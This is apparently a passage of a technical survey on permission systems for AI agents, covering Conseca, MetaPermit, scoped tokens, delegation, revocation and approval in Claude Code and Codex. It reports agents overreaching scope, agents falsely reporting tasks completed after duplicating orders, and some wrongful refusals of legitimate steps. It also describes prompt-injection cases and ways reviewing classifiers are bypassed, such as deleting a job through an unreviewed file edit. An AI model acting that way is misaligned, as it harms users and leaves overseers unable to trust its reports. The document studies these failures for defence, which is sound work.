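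3. The model writes a policy that states, for each kind of command, whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like and why.
4. The agent, which does read emails and files, proposes commands. Ordinary code compares each one with the policy, and returns the written reason to the agent when it refuses.

For the task "get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the sample policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send mail only from Alice's account, only to work addresses, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject. The recipient condition restricts the agent, but the subject condition doesn't, because the agent writes the subject line and can include the word. So even a policy written from trusted context can depend on a fact that the requester supplies.

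Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and averaged the results over five trials. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, since every task required writing something. Some of Conseca's losses were in effect false denials. It refused steps that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file, and the agent could not find another way to finish.

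The security test used one planted email, which asked for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where forwarding was arguably appropriate. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often Conseca wrongly permits an action, and Tsai and Bagdasarian don't report how accurate the policies are. Writing a policy can take several seconds per task. The prototype ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably complete more tasks.

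The main limitation, which a better model would not remove, is that the policy writer sees only trusted context. If the user asks the agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, the policy writer has to decide what to allow without seeing the email. Trusting more context helps, but gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian mention that even an email address can contain instructions. So can the file names that their prototype trusts, since an attacker may be able to choose an attachment's name. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that the design assumes the policy-writing model is safe. It adds that a compromised agent could predict the policy and combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful result.

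According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google now uses the Conseca design as a policy engine in its agent platform. In the engine that Google Cloud documents, a language model judges every proposed call as it arrives, whereas in the Conseca prototype the model writes a policy that ordinary code enforces. The judge also receives the conversation history, so it can consider what has happened during the task, but if that history contains retrieved text, instructions planted there could also influence the judge.

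### MetaPermit: inferred attributes under fixed rules

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, let the model read untrusted text but restrict what it can answer. For each proposed call, a language model receives the user's request, a description of the tool, the arguments and the results of earlier calls. It must then fill in five attributes:

- whether the user wants an action or only a conversation;
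- whether the request is clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible;
- whether the risk is high or low;
- whether the tool serves the request directly, is a prerequisite for it, merely supports it, or is misaligned with it;
- whether the arguments are aligned with the request.

The engine then applies the first of nine fixed rules that matches. The last rule denies everything else. Incomplete or unreadable answers also lead to a denial.

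Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500 that he overpaid. Her transaction list contains a note from Eve, written as if by Alice, that tells the agent to send $1,500 to Eve. If the agent proposes that transfer, the model should record that Alice wants an action, that her request is clear, that the risk is high and that a transfer tool serves the request directly. It should also record that the arguments are misaligned, because the recipient doesn't match the request. The fourth rule then denies the call, which a rule about tools alone would have allowed. The agent gets the reason and can try again with Bob's account. An auditor can later read the five values and the rule that denied the call.

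The tests covered 157 tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark whose tasks are more open-ended and sometimes include useful instructions from third parties. Five styles of planted instruction produced 7,545 attack cases. The same model served as both agent and judge.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, MetaPermit | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, MetaPermit |
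|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% | 0.08% | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.49% | 0.00% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 9.01% | 1.50% | 45.6% | 31.9% |

The 0.08% represents six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no malicious call went through. False permits were therefore very rare with the larger models, at least against these attacks, but not with the small one.

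The averages hide large drops in task completion. With Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 69.1% to 19.2% on the open-ended GitHub tasks and from 45.1% to 9.3% on shopping tasks. Ma and colleagues don't report a rate of false denials, but MetaPermit changes the agent only by adding the check, so wrongful refusals are the most likely cause. The judge's instructions support this explanation because they tell it to treat a value found only in tool results as misaligned unless the request makes it necessary, and many legitimate values in open-ended work come from tool results.

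CaMeL, a defence that plans only from trusted input, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either large model. Ma and colleagues trace many of its failures with MiniMax to incomplete programs written by the model, so the design alone does not explain the zero score.

To test the judge directly, Ma and colleagues gave it 95 malicious calls along with planted text containing the rules and instructions on which values to choose. It permitted none of the calls, though with 95 trials a true failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. The planted text switched the risk attribute from high to low in 16.8% of calls, but did not change the judgement about arguments in any of them. MetaPermit's safety against these attacks therefore depended heavily on comparing the call with the user's words, and hardly at all on the model's assessment of risk.

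The probe also casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' claim that retrieved text cannot affect the attributes for action and clarity because these depend only on the user's request. The action attribute changed to a permissive value in two calls (2.1%) and clarity in one (1.1%). These changes may be random variation, but the model infers all five values together from a prompt that includes the tool results, so nothing prevents retrieved text from affecting those two. Inferring them in a separate model call that received only the user's request would keep retrieved text from influencing them.

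Fixed rules do not make the decisions fully repeatable either. When Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each, the five values were identical across all runs for only 6% of the queries, and the final verdict was identical for 42%. A model that answered "permit" or "deny" directly gave the same verdict every time for 32%, so the rules offset some of the model's inconsistency. Ma and colleagues do not measure how often the inferred attributes are correct or how much time or money inferring them takes. Each new tool call requires at least one extra model call.

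### Risk scores and a model's own doubt

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, address tasks that no existing policy covers. They build on task-based access control, which grants the permissions for one task and withdraws them when it ends. The agent submits its goal, and a judging model drafts a policy that lists the tools and operations the goal requires. The judge then produces two numbers. One is the risk R of the task, which in the simplest version is the highest risk score ρ(s) of any tool s in the policy. The other is v, the judge's uncertainty about its own policy, from 0 to 1. The request goes to a human security officer if

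R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty,

where the two thresholds are the operator's choice. Otherwise the system approves the request automatically.

In one worked example, an agent plans to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement from backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has 7.0, so the plan's risk, R, is the higher score, 9.5. The judge puts its uncertainty, v, at 0.75. R exceeds its threshold of 8.0 and v exceeds its threshold of 0.6, so an analyst reviews the plan and approves it, and the agent receives a credential that lasts ten minutes. In the other example, an agent counts new sales leads and posts the total to Slack. R is 3.0 and v is 0.10, both below the thresholds, so the plan doesn't need human review.

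This is only a proposal. Fleming and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and ran no experiment, so they report no measurements of accuracy, false permits or denials, or cost. They leave two large problems to future work: making the uncertainty estimates match the real chance of error, and protecting both numbers from prompt injection.

The risk score is the more trustworthy half. The individual scores can come from an inventory of business systems or from data labels, both of which people maintain. Fleming and colleagues have the judge calculate the maximum of these scores, but ordinary code could do that, and then an attacker couldn't change the result by persuading the judge. If the judge left a dangerous tool out of the policy, the score would be lower, but the agent wouldn't get the tool either. Using the maximum ignores accumulated risk, so twenty moderately risky operations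 score the same as one.

The uncertainty estimate is much less reliable. One suggested method is to run the judge several times and measure how far its answers differ, but this multiplies the compute needed and detects only inconsistency. A planted instruction can make the judge give the same wrong answer every time, which would register as low uncertainty. High uncertainty is therefore a good reason for the agent to stop and ask, but the agent shouldn't proceed just because uncertainty is low.

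### Which facts may widen a permission

A fact can safely widen a permission if neither the agent nor anyone whose text the agent reads can set it, and someone with authority over the resource vouches for it. Other facts can still be useful for refusing calls.

| Fact | May it widen a permission? |
|---|---|
| Time on the decision point's own clock | Yes |
| Deployment label | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the inventory |
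| Open incident ticket | Yes, if an engineer or independent monitor opened it |
| Explicit request from an authenticated user | Yes, within the user's own authority |
| Owner's label on the data | Yes, while it stays attached to the data |
| Tool server's description of its own tool | Only if the operator trusts the server |
| Purpose, risk or sensitivity inferred by a model | No, only narrow |
| A model's confidence in its own judgement | No, only narrow |

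The last two rows follow the role-centric model, in which context can remove permissions but never add any. Let V be the calls that verified facts permit, and I the calls that a model's inferences permit. If the system allows only V ∩ I, an attacker who controls every inference still cannot make a call outside V. A wrong inference can only block useful work or fail to block a bad call already in V. Similarly, a model may raise a sensitivity label from "internal" to "confidential", but only the owner should lower it.

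According to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, Google's platform blocks every connection that an access policy does not explicitly grant, and a model then checks the connections that remain. MetaPermit, as tested, has no fixed policy limiting what it can allow, so the attributes it infers can grant permission. It would be safer with such a policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian likewise expect developers to combine Conseca with hand-written policies or user confirmation when the stakes are high, such as when an agent unlocks a door.

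The protection depends on how strict V is. If the verified rules let Alice's agent pay any account, V includes the transfer to Eve, and preventing it depends on the model noticing the wrong name. Administrators may also be tempted to loosen V once a model filters the requests. If they allow payments to anyone because "the model checks them", the model's guess decides which payments go through. A fixed limit on the amount, or a list of known payees, keeps the worst case tolerable when that guess is wrong.

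## Permissions limited by task and time

Even with a cap on the amount it may pay, Alice's agent can still pay someone tomorrow, when she has asked for nothing. Companies often give agents this kind of standing authority. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an agent typically gets its credentials when someone configures it, and then has access during every task to all the tools its role might need. Companies can instead issue credentials for one task and let them expire when it ends, so that an attacker who later gains control of the agent has no credentials to misuse.

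### From a task to a token

Task-based access control (TBAC) gives such grants a formal definition. In the version that Fleming and colleagues use, the function τ_tools(t) lists the tools that a task t needs, and τ_trans(t, s) lists the operations it needs on each tool s. The policy Π for the task consists of all the resulting pairs:

Π = {(s, tx) | s ∈ τ_tools(t), tx ∈ τ_trans(t, s)}.

Their sales agent, for example, has to read the day's new leads in the customer database and post the total to Slack, which gives Π = {(database, read), (Slack, post)}. The agent can't edit a lead or read other people's messages. But Π doesn't restrict the channel or the content of the post, so the agent could still publish customers' phone numbers in any channel it can access. The operator can prevent that by defining a narrower operation, such as "post to the sales channel", or by adding rules about arguments,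 as Progent does.

In the traditional design, an authorisation service finds Π in a database of known tasks. A token service writes Π into a short-lived token and signs it. An enforcement point in front of each tool then checks the signature, the expiry time and whether Π contains the requested pair. The agent can't add a pair or extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature. The expiry time also ends the permissions when nobody records the end of a task, for example because the agent crashed. If the task is new and a model writes Π from the agent's own description, Π is only as reliable as that description.

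### MiniScope: the smallest permission for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive the permissions from the agent's plan by calculation instead of asking a model. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each covering a set of methods such as "read a message". Several scopes can cover the same method (in Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods), so choosing a scope for each method separately may give the agent too much. MiniScope instead solves

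minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, such that the chosen scopes cover every planned call.

Here x_v is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods that the scope permits.

If the plan needs scopes that the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, checks each call and forwards it with those credentials if the permissions cover it. At the end of the session, it discards everything the user hasn't made permanent. A session corresponds only roughly to a task, since one conversation may contain several tasks.

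In tests with invented requests for ten real applications, MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%. When language models chose the scopes themselves, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use to access users' accounts, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 methods but needed only 32. The extra permissions let it modify and delete mail, although the interface offered only reading.

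The result is the smallest permission for the plan, which may be more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose an unnecessarily privileged tool more than 30% of the time. If a planted email persuades the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope will work out the permission for deleting, and the user has to notice that the request makes no sense. The cost function is also crude, because it assigns a higher cost to a scope with three harmless reads than to one with a single destructive method. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Two sets with the same cost could expose quite different data.

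### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

MiniScope covers a single agent, but agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which authority can only shrink on the way. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the permitted resources, action types and data classifications, and the combinations of actions that the policy forbids. When an agent delegates, the system combines its scope S₁ with the scope S₂ of the recipient's role:

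S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

If the sales agent hands the counting to a helper whose role permits reading and editing the customer database, the helper may only read it, because the sales agent may only read it. Prohibitions also accumulate across agents, so if the policy forbids reading confidential files and sending external mail in the same session, one agent can't do the reading and leave the sending to another.

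A signed envelope carries these limits, along with budgets and an expiry time. At each handover, a gateway outside the model narrows the scope and signs the envelope again. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lets the delegating agent propose permissions for each subtask, up to a maximum that the system sets before any agent reads outside text.

Muruaga ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and the system gave the expected answer in all of them. Muruaga also inserted a malicious call directly after the agent's first legitimate one in AgentDojo tasks, so that the results would not depend on a model's resistance to attack. The success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks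 that still succeeded used a type of action that the legitimate task also needed.

The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised data theft from zero to 39.9%. The history also covers only one session, so the protection doesn't stop an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next.

Budgets shrink in a similar way. Each agent inherits its parent's spending so far, so no agent has more left than the one above it. This does not by itself limit two agents at the same level, because both inherit a spend of zero if the parent has spent nothing.

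### One item, two buyers

In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both hold valid tokens and stay within their limits, but the user receives two items. A signed token can't prevent this because its contents don't change when another agent spends. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents checking only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget.

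A shared record of purchases is not enough to enforce a limit if agents check it and update it in separate steps. Agents A and B could both read that one item remains, and then both buy one. The check and the reservation have to be one indivisible (atomic) step. Let L be the limit, u the quantity used and r the quantity reserved. A request for q items succeeds only if u + r + q ≤ L, and in the same step the record adds q to r. If L = 1 and nothing has been used or reserved, A's request for one item raises r to 1, and B's request then fails because u + r + q would be 2.

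| Event | Used (u) | Reserved (r) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A requests one item | 0 | 1 | Reservation succeeds |
| Agent B requests one item | 0 | 1 | Refused, since 0 + 1 + 1 > 1 |
| The shop confirms A's order | 1 | 0 | Limit reached |

The system can also divide the budget in advance. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent's own cost plus its children's budgets to fit within the parent's budget. Here that sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the system would refuse the delegation before either agent started. *Concordat* (2026) enforces a similar rule by deducting each child's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a child a negative one.

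Dividing the budget means the agents don't need a shared ledger while they work, but it is less flexible. If only A has an allowance for an item and A's shop has sold out, B can't buy it elsewhere. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites 63 documented budget overruns in production systems, the kind of failure both methods are meant to prevent.

### A retry after a timeout

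Even a single purchasing agent can buy twice if it resends an order after the connection times out. The shop may never have received the first order, may have completed it, or may still be processing it.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 episodes on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing. When the service had completed the action and only its reply was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked for the result before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, they found no result, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

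Better judgement can't close this gap, because after a timeout and an empty search the agent has the same evidence whether the order is lost or delayed. If the agent always completes a lost order within time T, and completed orders take up to λ to appear in a search, it will duplicate any order delayed by more than T + λ, since the two cases look identical until then. Waiting works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour still failed in 16% of episodes.

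The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that many services already use to recognise a repeated order. When Li let every write accept a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it later.

Models do not reliably reuse a valid key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, found that one model did so in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called another key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when that other key had a more neutral name. The software around the model should therefore attach the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. In the purchase example, that key would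 change if B took over from A, or if A retried after the window closed. A key tied to the reservation would stay the same in both cases.

The reservation is still necessary, because another shop won't recognise the first shop's key. The item has to stay reserved while the outcome is unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* returns a reservation only on verified proof that the request had no effect, and forfeits it if nobody can ever establish the outcome. Never buying two therefore means that the user may sometimes go without the item. The proof should come from the shop rather than the agent, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate.

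### What revocation can undo

Suppose the user withdraws permission partway through a task. Zhou and Zhang show that the effect depends on how far the work has gone.

| Stage at revocation | What revocation prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before a read | The read | Nothing from that source |
| After the agent has stored the data | Further reads | The stored copy, which needs its own controls on use and release |
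| After the agent has submitted a request | New requests and retries | The original request, unless the service can cancel it |
| After a recipient has received information | Further deliveries | The recipient's copy |

A refund can compensate for an unwanted purchase, but nothing comparable exists for a disclosure.

Delegation makes it harder to decide whose authority should end. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to an agent that looks up customer records. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, a system that cuts off everything below it will also break billing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as links in a graph G that starts from trusted sources. Removing link e should end the authority of exactly these agents:

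T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

These are the agents that a chain of delegations reached before the removal and that no chain reaches afterwards. The records agent stays authorised through billing.

In replayed workflows, VERA kept all 320 shared agents that had another valid source of authority, while cutting off the whole branch kept none. In all 880 cases where a withdrawal should have reached agents outside one organisation's systems, a cascade confined to those systems missed them. These results confirm that the implementation follows its definition. They don't show how often either failure occurs in practice, because the workloads were artificial.

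Revocations can't always be processed separately. Removing either the scheduling link or the billing link leaves the records agent authorised, but removing both should cut it off. A system that calculates the two effects separately and combines them would revoke nothing. On random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have lost authorisation in about 21% of cases. VERA assumes that any one valid delegation is enough, so it doesn't fit an agent that needs two managers' consent.

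A revocation notice must still reach every service, and VERA leaves its delivery to another system. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to v(TTL + δ) calls can go through after revocation, where v is the rate of calls, TTL the lifetime of the permission and δ the delay before the notice arrives. At one call a second with a five-second delay, a ten-minute token allows up to 605 calls after revocation, and a one-minute token allows up to 65.

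### When permission expires before the work is done

Short token lifetimes also interrupt legitimate work. In Fleming and colleagues' incident example, the agent has ten minutes to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement. If the restoration takes twenty minutes, the token could expire after the agent has taken the old database offline but before the new one works. The agent should check that enough time remains before it takes the database offline, and it should keep a narrow permission to finish or reverse what it has started. A token service can also renew the token, but only on evidence from outside the agent, such as an incident that an engineer has kept open, because renewing it whenever the agent asks would in effect make the permission permanent.

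Frequent expiry also makes more work for users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and report that users had to confirm 18% to 60% of them, depending on their habits. Users who always chose "always allow" answered only the first few questions, so that is the easiest choice for a busy person, but it removes the time limit. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from keeping privileges to a minimum over the whole life of a grant. A system can check every call correctly and still leave an agent with authority it no longer needs.

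Muruaga measured how much work the limits in *Bounded Agents* prevented. Across 949 pairings of a legitimate task with an attack, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions blocked only for lack of approval. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. Muruaga doesn't separate expiry from the other restrictions, but the difference shows that some of the blocked work was legitimate and that exceptions could allow it to proceed. Operators who often see such refusals will be tempted to lengthen every grant. If they record which expiries interrupted legitimate work, they can lengthen only the grants that need it.

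## When the rule says ask: human approval, automated review and standing rules

Muruaga's tests used a simulated approver, which never got tired or slept. Real approvers do both, and this matters because many policies for agents can return "ask" as well as "allow" and "deny". When a policy returns "ask", a person can approve or refuse each action as it comes up, or a model can review it in the person's place. The user can also write a standing rule in advance that settles a whole class of actions.

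Suppose the online shop changes Rule 2 so that a write to production returns "ask". At 02:40 the on-call engineer gets a message with the proposed connection limit and has to answer it. The shop could instead have a model compare the change with the incident ticket, or write a rule that permits any limit below 500. The engineer knows the most about that night's outage but has just woken up and may miss a mistake. A rule's author can think it through while alert, although they have to guess in advance what the outage will be like.

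### How Claude Code and Codex combine them

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses all three methods. Users can write allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools and commands. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules, rather than the model. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule settles a call, the outcome depends on the permission mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six of these modes.

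| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | The user decides |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits, common file commands | The user decides |
| `plan` | Reads, and commands a reviewing model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Reads, edits in the project folder, and whatever a reviewing model approves | Claude looks for another way, and after repeated blocks the user decides |
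| `dontAsk` | Reads and pre-approved tools | The program refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Deny and ask rules still apply |

Interactive terminal and code-editor sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that have configured Claude Code for US health-privacy law, where they still start in Manual. In auto mode, the user's rules apply first. Most reads and project-folder edits then go ahead, and a second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text planted in a web page cannot reach it directly.

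Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, but it rereads the limit from the transcript at every check. Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove the limit and recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. Yue attributed the loss of her inbox instruction to compaction. To approve an action in conversation, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The approval normally covers that action once.

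OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. A separate setting determines whether it may ask to cross that boundary, and the user can have a reviewing agent decide. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer; under manual approval, each would have interrupted the user. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

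An "ask" rule needs a fallback for when nobody is available to answer. Claude Code's scripted runs start in Manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval, unless the operator has set up a rule or another program to approve it. With that default, the shop's agent could diagnose an outage at night but couldn't repair it.

### What people catch when they approve every action

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth reading.

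To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having a person review the commands auto mode allowed would have added very little.

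Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, because after many harmless requests people stop reading and press "yes" out of habit. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start, which could explain part of the drop. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it supported the company's decision to make auto mode the default. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful with their own work to match the classifier on these commands.

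Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule removes tedious prompts about harmless scripts, but it also lets the agent run anything it can write in Python. Clinicians in hospitals likewise often override medication alerts.

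Asking for approval only when an agent uses a tool on a short list of dangerous ones can protect people's attention. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA does this. CUGA writes code to carry out a task. Before the code runs, a separate check scans it for listed tools and, if it finds one, pauses for a person's approval. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded malicious request gets past an earlier filter, but the check pauses the agent just before it would delete a database. The paper doesn't measure how often people then make the right choice.

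### What automated review misses

A reviewing model doesn't get tired, and it does well when an action is plainly dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of those based on planted instructions. They also warn that testers misled it. Ordinary requests with unclear limits are much harder for a reviewing model to judge.

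*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such requests with a benchmark called AmPermBench. In its 128 prompts, a user asks an agent to delete old code branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items the wording could cover and how much harm a mistake would do. An answer key lists the items the agent may touch. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's own job for that ticket but not a colleague's job with a similar name.

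Ji and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and recorded 253 actions that changed something. The answer key didn't permit 142 of these, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% for overeager actions in real use, but Ji and colleagues point out that the figures aren't comparable, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A language model judged the actions, and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50.

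Some of the misses came from actions the classifier never reviewed. Auto mode exempts edits in the project folder because developers can review them later through version control. In the test environment, files in that folder represented the jobs and stored objects, so when the usual command was unavailable, the agent could delete an object by editing a file. In one traced example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but an unreviewed edit removed the same job from the file. Few real storage services can be emptied that way, so this gap is probably smaller in practice, but it would exist wherever a live system reads its settings from the project folder. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

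Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a more basic cause. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex and on Qwen Code, the Qwen team's coding agent. The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention owners.

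A reviewer can't apply a limit that nobody has stated, so these miss rates partly measure how much the requests left out. A miss would still cause harm, because a colleague's files would be gone. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state which environment, owner and component it covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
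|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's starting rate differs from the 54% above because its reviewer did not always repeat its decisions. On the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three separate rounds.)

Using a stronger reviewing model did not make up for the missing sentence about scope. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model declined to give verdicts and the program treats a missing verdict as a block. Tool results helped only when the scope was stated, because learning that a job belongs to Bob is useful to a reviewer only if it has also been told that Bob's jobs are off limits. Across ten model settings, tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated, but under the original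 requests the rate was 58% without them and 62% with them.

A reviewing model may approve an action outside a stated limit because it also weighs other factors, such as risk. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. A deny rule would have stopped all 76, but the reviewer blocked only the 46 it considered high-risk and 14 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. It approved the other 16, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

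Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, these scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own. An agent could ask for the missing limit, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This spares the user an interruption but leaves the reviewer without the information it most needs.

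### Do people write rules that decide anything?

Standing rules might avoid this problem, since people could state their limits once, before they get tired. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

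One group approved or refused every action. A second group used automated review, in which a model had sorted the actions beforehand into those to allow and those to pass to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for that group.

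| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed most of the required actions in all three groups. The rules led to fewer prompts than per-action approval, but it is unclear whether they saved time. The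 estimated saving was about 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

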